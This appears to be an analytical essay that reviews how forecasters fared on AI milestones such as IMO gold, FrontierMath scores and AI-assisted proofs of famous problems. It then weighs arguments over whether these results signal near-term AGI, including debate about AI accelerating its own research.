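| 2025 | LEAP experts | 23% of them expected FrontierMath to saturate by the end of 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
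| 2025 | Benjamin Todd | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 94% in September 2026 |
| 2025 | Benjamin Todd | 7% chance of a Millennium-type result by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus users | Riemann hypothesis resolved in about 2035 | 20 November 2026 |

### Olympiad gold

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which their odds would clearly differ, and chose whether an AI system could win gold at the IMO by 2025 under the contest's time limits. Christiano raised his estimate after looking at past papers, because some years' problems suit machines and a system would have four chances. He gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem on a paper, which seemed a better test of ability. That distinction was perceptive, because the models of 2025 won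 gold by solving five fairly easy problems and failed on the sixth. Still, even Yudkowsky thought gold was unlikely, giving it a 16% chance.

Later in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to the institute, they stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. Besides olympiad gold, they forecast scores on MATH (a set of contest problems), MMLU, and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts). The figures below, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group gave to the actual results.

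| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU had also been too low. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the actual scores were far into the upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible.

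### What one surprise is worth

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Since AI won gold, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. Both scores are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

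The logarithmic score is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The superforecasters scored 5.4 bits and the experts 3.5. The 1.9-bit difference means the experts gave gold 3.7 times as much probability. A reader who trusted the two groups equally beforehand and treats their forecasts as rival theories of AI progress should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, or 79% to 21%.

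If no system had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored only 0.1 bits better. It would take about 20 such questions ending in "no" to offset one ending in "yes" (17 on the Brier score). The comparison between the groups therefore depends almost entirely on whether the questions include one rare event that occurs.

Christiano had worked through the same arithmetic before the event. With Yudkowsky at 16% and Christiano at 8%, a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit, doubling the weight of his opinion relative to Christiano's. Without a gold medal, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit. But Christiano thought it would be unreasonable for onlookers to shift their trust that far, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully.

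Multiplying the ratios in the table for the tournament's four AI questions gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. The evidence is weaker than that because the questions weren't independent. Faster progress in language models raised all four results at once, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Across all 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The experts may have been closer on AI simply because they expected more change in every field. On the climate questions, both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50.

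### Research mathematics

The forecasts for research mathematics were worse. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The respondents estimated when AI would have an even chance of being able to do each of 39 tasks. They expected proving theorems good enough for top journals to take 22 years. Their longest forecast was 27 years, for solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, compared with 17 years for wiring a new house.

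AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the following year's survey, in which the median date for AI to solve a Millennium-type problem was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after that survey. In the 2023 version of the question, a task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to. By that standard, AI had arguably reached the milestone by late 2025.

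Survey dates like these depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by fixed years, and the other half in which year it would reach fixed probabilities. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first wording gave a forecast of 34 years and the second gave 17. But different wording would not have moved a forecast from 2054 to 2026.

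The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) had more information, since they answered in 2025. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave about 30%.

How these forecasts score will depend partly on the question's wording, which counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. Clay's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030.

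Mayland was more optimistic mainly because Hassabis had said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether to take Hassabis seriously or assume he was exaggerating. The timing was nearly right, though another company solved one first.

Since the first proof appeared in September 2026, Clay cannot accept it before late 2028. Mayland's 2% for 2027 will almost certainly earn an excellent score even though AI produced the mathematics in 2026, so such scores partly measure how closely people read the rules. Todd calls his own 7% "woefully off", but it will also score well if he gave it in answer to the panel's question.

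The resolution of the Riemann hypothesis surprised people who had already seen the Navier–Stokes proof. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus collectively expected a resolution in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement they expected it in about 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't keep their predictions up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

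AI forecasts were no better than human ones. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave the attempt a 0.05% chance of working within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". At a constant rate, 0.05% every 40 days is about 4.5% per decade. Litt, who turned out to be far too pessimistic, had given 15% in January, before most of the year's results. Claude later concluded that its biggest mistake was failing to consider why it was being asked, since someone who asks for the odds of a surprising event may have just heard that it happened.

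### Forecasts that were close

Some forecasters did well over a single year. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, about where AI would be at the end of 2025. Many were early in their careers, and half of them expected machines that beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

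| Benchmark | Kind of task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |

The 40% forecast for FrontierMath was accurate, but it depended heavily on respondents who had already seen o3's score. OpenAI announced the model, with a score of about 25%, in the middle of the survey. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024. Those who answered afterward were also a little lucky, since the version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored much lower.

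In the 2022 tournament, a formula that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change were both more accurate than the typical individual forecaster. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than most individuals, but did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. These formulas are a good defence against wishful thinking, but one that assumes no change could not have predicted an olympiad medal.

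### Predictions that came too early

AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, a development that the scenario places a year ahead takes about 18 months. Progress on software benchmarks and the speed-up that AI gives to AI research both lagged behind the forecast, the latter mainly because they had overestimated how large the speed-up already was in early 2025.

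Company leaders also predicted dates that were too early. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions and counted only the IMO gold medal as correct. Three of the four misses were predictions for 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce, Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of code, and Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human. Todd judges the leaders less harshly, writing in his review that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done quite well.

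Hassabis's forecast about mathematics was about right, while Altman's and Amodei's forecasts about work were too early. These are only a few remarks, but the pattern is consistent with AI having done better in contests than on paid projects. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Revenue exceeded the forecasts. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Even AI 2027 forecast too little, with an annual rate of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when by Todd's count Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Customers evidently found the systems worth paying for well before the systems could do whole jobs.

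### Why forecasters were too slow

Todd offers three explanations, mostly by admitting to the mistakes himself.

He had misread progress on a logarithmic scale. If scores tend to double, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a benchmark score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. After six months it is 4%. Someone who expects two more points every six months would predict 12% two and a half years from the start, but the actual score would be 64%.

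A percentage score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so odds, the number of problems solved for each one missed, are a better measure at high scores. On FrontierMath, 25% is odds of 1 to 3 and 40% is 2 to 3, so the odds doubled between o3's announcement and the end of 2025. Another doubling in 2026 would give 4 to 3, or 57%. The released o3 scored only 10% in April 2025, and measured from there the odds rose sixfold in about eight months. Another sixfold rise would give 4 to 1, or 80%, by about August 2026. The 94% reported in September is nearly 16 to 1. Using odds would therefore have removed much of Todd's error but not all of it, and Epoch AI's repairs to faulty problems probably account for some of the rest.

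The second explanation is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable at the time but proved too low when the faster trend continued. He did well where he assumed it would continue. For example, METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Most people expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which still looked on track in October.

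Finally, Todd had assumed a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he had also doubted language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, but changed his mind when they began to solve important open problems. GPT-6 Astra's low score on open Erdős problems suggests that the gap exists, but it was narrower than people thought, and a company with enough computing power could try thousands of problems and publish the solutions that worked.

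Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting the mathematical breakthroughs in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Hindsight in choosing the forecasts

A review like Todd's can easily exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. As of October 2026, a forecast that something would happen in 2030 or 2040 can be proved too late, if the event has already happened, but not yet too early. Any of these forecasts already proved wrong must therefore have underestimated progress, even if forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction. The fairest tests use questions whose deadlines have passed, and on those the record is more mixed. The tournament's AI forecasts were too low, AI Digest's were close on average, and AI 2027's were too high.

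AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias. It selects the public predictions that drew the most attention, and people get attention by predicting that something enormous is about to happen, so four misses out of five is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

The Riemann hypothesis result is harder to dismiss as a milestone chosen after the fact. Yudkowsky wrote, in the post Mowshowitz reproduces, that people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other challenge. He gives no count, but Aaronson, who has a different background, supports him. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written two months before the Riemann proof, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved major mathematical problems, including the Millennium problems. He is annoyed by people who say after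 each new result that nobody ever doubted AI could do it. Dated forecasts help to check that claim. In the 2023 survey, around 250 researchers gave estimates for the Millennium-type problem, and their combined forecast put it decades away.

### Whether AGI dates should move

Moving every forecast forward by the same factor would be too crude. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the Millennium-type problem was forecast to take 27 years and took about three, or about nine times as fast. The same survey gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Dividing that wait by nine gives a date in 2026, but no such machines exist.

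The researchers also got the order of events wrong. They expected AI to solve the famous problem in about 2050, three years after machines could do everything that workers do. Those forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because workers don't normally solve Millennium problems. But the researchers clearly thought such a problem would be one of the last things AI managed, and AI solved it before it could wire a house. A good part of the surprise is therefore about mathematics, which turned out to suit AI much better than people had supposed.

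One person's forecasts in several fields help to separate the two effects. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, made two predictions for the year in each of five fields, one with an 80% chance and one with a 20% chance. By mid-August AI had solved the hardest IMO problem and had arguably fulfilled one of the 20% predictions by doing the mathematics for a paper in a top journal. It had also finished a Pokémon game. Progress on short films was roughly on schedule. It was unclear whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and AI was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100.

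The blog estimated that progress overall was 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead, but said this should not automatically raise its estimated odds of the most extreme outcomes. The tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. The same is true of nearly every milestone people have forecast, because a forecast can be scored only if its question has a clear answer.

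It is still reasonable to revise AGI forecasts somewhat, because the forecasts for task length and revenue, which don't concern mathematics, were also too low. The results remove the main reason for an AGI date based on the belief that AI could not produce new ideas, but they are much weaker evidence against a date based on doubts about reliability or about long projects with no clear test. One betting market seems to have reacted too strongly. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the odds of someone settling P vs NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% had been too low but calls the new price an overreaction.

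A good record on short-run questions does not show whose long-run views to trust. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later. The tournament's organisers found almost no correlation between accuracy so far and beliefs about risks over the rest of the century. Their next questions will be resolved in 2030. On one of these, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

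## Whether expert results are evidence of general capability

The milestones came earlier than most forecasters expected, but this is evidence that AGI is near only if such results are more likely when AGI is near. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, and then AI proves a famous theorem. Suppose also that the proof had a 50% chance of appearing by now if AGI is that near and a 25% chance if it is not. In 100 imagined worlds, AGI is near in 20, and the proof appears in 10 of those. The proof also appears in 20 of the 80 worlds where AGI is further off. AGI is therefore near in 10 of the 30 worlds where the proof appears, so the estimate should rise from 20% to 33%.

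If the two chances are 50% and 45%, the proof appears in 10 of the 20 worlds and 36 of the 80, and the estimate rises only to about 22%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the chances, which is about 1.1 to 1 here and 2 to 1 in the other case. People who agree that the Riemann proof is correct and was very hard to find can still disagree about this ratio.

Some of the disagreement comes from what people expected to happen if AGI was not near. AI progress might have been about to stall, or it might have been lopsided, with AI improving at mathematics while staying poor at most jobs. Suppose someone gave each of these possibilities a 40% chance, leaving 20% for AGI being near, and thought the proof had a 5% chance of appearing if progress stalled and a 45% chance if it was lopsided. The average is 25%, so the estimate for AGI again rises to 33%. The estimate for lopsided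 progress also rises, to 60%, while the estimate for a stall falls to about 7%. Because the proof is mainly evidence against a stall, someone who had never taken a stall seriously, and so started with 80% on lopsided progress, would move only from 20% to 22% on AGI.

The milestones are also not independent evidence. The olympiad medals and the famous proofs share causes, and after the Navier–Stokes proof, another great proof was less surprising whatever one believed about AGI. Treating the milestones as independent would therefore overstate their combined weight. Five independent results that each doubled the odds, for example, would raise a probability from 20% to 89%.

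### Scores that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If the same is true of AI models, a model's result in mathematics is evidence of how well it does other tasks.

Burnham looked for such a pattern in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight, and the weights were similar, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.25 for the lower tiers of FrontierMath and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means two benchmarks rank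 the models in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.68 even for benchmarks from different categories.

Release dates explain a lot of this agreement. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children between 5 and 15 because both increase with age. If release date accounted for 70% of the variance on each of two benchmarks and nothing else linked them, their correlation would still be 0.7. Comparing models of the same age is more useful, and it shows weaker agreement. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 was clearly better at Epoch AI's own work.

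The index can't show whether there is one underlying ability, because it assumes there is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the method gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a single difficulty on the same scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the result with IQ and argues that the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same thing. Skills that no benchmark tests do not affect the index.

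Burnham also found a weaker second pattern, in which some models were good at operating computers but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all Claude models from Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents.

Burnham describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one separately because customers want models that can do many things. Burnham treats Claude's pattern of scores as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. They are now exceptional at it, but outsiders cannot tell whether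 general progress or separate work on mathematics caused the improvement.

The way AI developers buy training material also suggests that a model's skill in a field depends on training specific to that field. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, the purchase of a foreign company with borrowed money. A data company hires an expert in such deals to build a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and an AI developer trains its model there. Developers buy thousands of these environments, which they would have less reason to do if one general ability covered every field.

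AGI could still arrive soon if models have to be trained separately for each kind of task. Burnham doubts there is any limit in principle to training them on everything, as long as growth and investment continue to pay for it. But in that case, a proof in number theory would be weak evidence about how soon models will be able to edit a film, because the two depend on separate work.

### General methods and general skills

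The history of AI is better evidence of general capability than the correlations are. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Language models trained mostly on ordinary web text later overtook many specialised language programs. At the IMO, general models matched and then beat the specialised systems of 2024 within two years.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) gives two more examples. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also works for images. Developers first tried reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and people now use them in many other fields.

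These are examples of methods that work in many fields, rather than skills that transfer from one field to another. A company can use the same reinforcement learning methods for mathematics and for booking flights, but still need separate practice tasks for flights. Wiblin found that agents got better at errands when developers trained them on errands. The history makes it more likely that developers can extend AI to new fields, but it does not show that success in mathematics carries over to those fields without further training.

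### A warning sign named in advance

When AI solves a famous problem, a sceptic can reply that the problem happened to suit machines. Most milestones are open to this objection, but Yudkowsky's argument, in the post that Mowshowitz reproduces, avoids it. He thinks the objection was reasonable until November 2026, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because AI's success was not the reason people picked that problem as a warning sign.

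Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the stock is not an immediate danger, but the same equipment could enrich it further. The equipment corresponds to whatever training made the proof possible, and he expects that training to work on AI research too.

Naming the problem in advance removes the selection effect, but it does not show that the problem is a good test of general intelligence. Some of the founders of AI research expected that a program that played excellent chess would reveal a great deal about human thought, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and revealed very little. People picked the Riemann hypothesis because they believed that solving it would take something close to general intelligence, and the proof has put that belief in doubt.

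Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says it does not mean AGI has arrived, since AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. This is a good argument against the view that AGI is already here, but a weaker one against Yudkowsky, who is talking about what the methods will lead to.

AI would not need to be general to move from mathematics to AI research. Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." He still thinks AI could become very good at AI research because the field has enough measurable goals, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI systems that are better at research would then produce more general ones. Patel thinks they could make as much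 progress in a year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Cindy Wu objected that turning vague goals into measures a system can't game is hard, and is most of the work of making AGI. Patel replied that predicting unseen text already works as a measure, and that better learning methods tend to improve results on many measures at once. Both of Patel's points are reasonable, but a measure is useful for training only if people can apply it often, and new training methods are slow to test.

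Some evidence supports Patel. In November the evaluators at METR reported on AI research at Anthropic after spending three months inside the company. According to invertedpassion, METR found that the rate of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025 and attributed most of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. Anthropic would not let METR publish some of the data, and it had a reason to want an impressive result because it was about to sell shares to the public.

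### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four academics in philosophy, linguistics and computer science argue that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and argue that people should judge machines as they judge one another, by behaviour.

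According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest, named after Turing's test, requires only adequate conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The expert level requires olympiad gold, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly anyone makes. Chen and colleagues think the best models have met the first two levels, and that nobody expects a person to reach the third before calling them intelligent.

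In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message could in principle pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He argued that people infer intelligence from another person's answers partly because they know the answers came from a human brain, without help from a phone. He doesn't think using this information is biased, and he thinks ignoring it would be bad reasoning.

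This is the same point as the ratio in the Bayesian example. People without general ability rarely win olympiad medals, but a machine without it might. Language models are clearly not tables of stored replies, since they have proved new results, but Maudlin's argument requires only that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in one kind of system than in another.

Chen and colleagues would have a stronger case if they relied less on expert results and more on breadth. A 2026 model is at least passable at an enormous range of tasks, far wider than that of any earlier machine. But "almost all" cognitive tasks is a demanding standard, and the best agents still fail more than half of the Remote Labor Index projects.

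### What an exam measures

Exams and contests are useful for judging people because human abilities depend on one another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that an extreme weakness in one area usually impairs a person's overall functioning, so someone who performs very well in one area probably has no such weakness elsewhere. For example, an employer who hires a mathematics medallist can assume that the medallist is able to remember the previous day's meeting. A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures, and a test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines.

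Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made this argument about the American bar exam for lawyers. GPT-4 did well on it in 2023, but the exam stresses legal knowledge, which language models are good at recalling, over the practical skills that lawyers use with clients. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to whether it can practise law.

They also distinguish what a system can do from how people use it. Companies have to find uses for a new technology, make it reliable and reorganise work around it, which took decades with electricity. In Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), Narayanan and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, debated whether AI would be a runaway superintelligence or a normal technology. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt sudden economic change, but a weaker reason to doubt that AGI is near, unless AGI is defined by the work AI already does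 in the economy. It applies least to AI research, because AI companies can use their own models the day training ends.

The verifiability objection is that developers can give a model endless practice in mathematics because a computer can mark the answers, so a great proof was fairly likely even if AGI is far off. After OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system could be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not described its procedure, so outsiders could not tell which. The complaint is fair, because how strongly the proof suggests that AGI is near depends on how the model learned mathematics, and the companies know far more about this than anyone else.

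The usual reply, which is true, is that models have improved at work that no program can grade. This improvement is hard to explain if training taught them only mathematics, but it could have come from separate training for each kind of work, with human experts writing the grading criteria.

### Skill and the speed of learning

In 2019 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, skill alone is a poor measure because developers can increase it with more training. AlphaProof trained on 80 million formal problems to reach silver at the olympiad, whereas a student medallist has perhaps worked through a few thousand. Both can solve the problems, but only the student is likely to become competent at an unfamiliar task after a few examples.

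Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. This is true of chess skill, but how fast each one learns matters for predicting which would be better at Go by next month, and the AGI forecast is a question of that kind. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher who commented at Daily Nous, thinks Chen and colleagues overlook how much less efficiently models learn than people do, since a child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs.

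Chollet's objection is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has scored nearly perfectly in the unfamiliar worlds of ARC-AGI-3, at least with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. Patel still counts how quickly people learn new video games among their main advantages over AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo expects this kind of weakness to disappear quickly once AI automates AI research. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind is much more sceptical about such rapid progress, but still expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by next year.

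### Uneven profiles

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard theory of human abilities to divide this into ten areas, each worth ten points.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
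| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, because the definition requires only the arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus that an educated adult knows. The proofs of 2026 therefore could not raise the mathematics score. On this definition, progress towards AGI since 2025 has depended entirely on the other areas, above all memory, where GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information.

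Adding up the points may still overstate GPT-5's general capability. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system scoring 90% for speed and zero for memory would still get nine points for speed, although a system that retains nothing could hardly be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* compares models using several kinds of average, some of which penalise weak areas more heavily. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so it would give GPT-5 zero overall because GPT-5 scored zero in at least one area.

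Developers can partly make up for missing memory with software that stores notes and returns them to the model. Reynolds calls this faking persistence, but people keep notebooks too, and stored reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compared the models' weaknesses with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. He did not think such conditions stop a person from being generally intelligent. That seems right, and it supports Chen and colleagues. But a person with severe memory loss cannot do most jobs, so the same comparison counts against calling the models AGI in OpenAI's sense.

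*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing AI systems and a sample of people on ten mental faculties. A system might beat the median person on all ten, or score in the 99th percentile on some and below the median on others. "Human-level" would fairly describe the whole system only in the first case.

### Moving goalposts

People who think AGI is near often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. They say the sceptics claimed AI could not do original mathematics and, now that it has, ask for AI that can do a video editor's job. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". In his interview with Epoch AI, Litt warned of the same habit in mathematics, where a problem tends to look easy once a model has solved it.

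The charge of changing the standard is fair against anyone who said in advance that a proof would be convincing and then asked for something else. It doesn't apply to people who had always used a different standard. OpenAI's charter, for example, defined AGI by economically valuable work long before any of these proofs. Changing a standard can also be reasonable if people learn that it was a bad one, as they did with chess, though they should then admit that their old view of the task was wrong.

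People can also lower the standard for AGI. Huang said that AGI had arrived but did not define the term, so nobody can check whether he meant what people had earlier meant by it.

Hassabis set a hard standard for AGI before the main results of 2026. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that he regards high scores on fixed tests such as GPQA and SWE-bench as optimisation for narrow tasks and requires original thought from AGI. His "Einstein test" gives a system only the knowledge of an earlier time and asks it to make Einstein's discoveries. The cut-off is 1901 and the goal is the 1905 papers in 程's account, but Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* gives a cut-off of 1911 and general relativity as the goal.

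### Current dates

Hassabis has nonetheless shortened his own AGI timeline. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he thought AGI was very likely within five years in April, said three to five years in June, and said two to three years by October. The exact sequence is uncertain, since Kanchwala notes that other outlets give longer timelines for his earlier estimates.

Legg's date is even closer. On 25 November he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He explains his new date in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

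| Who | What they forecast | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A system with all human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation of work | Median of 2040 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

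These people are forecasting different things, so some of their dates are further apart than they look and others are closer. Legg's Minimal AGI would match typical people, whereas Kokotajlo's systems would outdo every expert. Erdil is the most sceptical person in the table, but his forecast has changed too. In 2025 he and Besiroglu gave an interview, also for Patel, headed "AGI will take another 3 decades".

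The Riemann proof was not the main cause of these changes. Hassabis gave his new date a month before it, and Patel published his a week before. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links many of November's revisions to METR's report on Anthropic. Patel did rely on AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics, but as a sign of what would happen in AI research. The main disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil is also about AI research, specifically how far AI could speed up its own development without more computer chips.

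### What each view predicted

Progress in mathematics has come with progress elsewhere, as expected if expert results reflect general ability. But systems have also stayed much weaker on tasks with few ways to check the answers, which is expected if the results reflect training on checkable tasks.

| Observation | View that predicted it |
|---|---|
| General models overtook specialised systems at the IMO | General ability |
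| AI became good at long projects in software and mathematics in the same year | General ability |
| The best Remote Labor Index score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months | General ability |
| Contest results stayed far ahead of freelance work throughout | Checkable tasks |
| Kimi K3 reached IMO gold level but solved none of First Proof's October problems | Checkable tasks |
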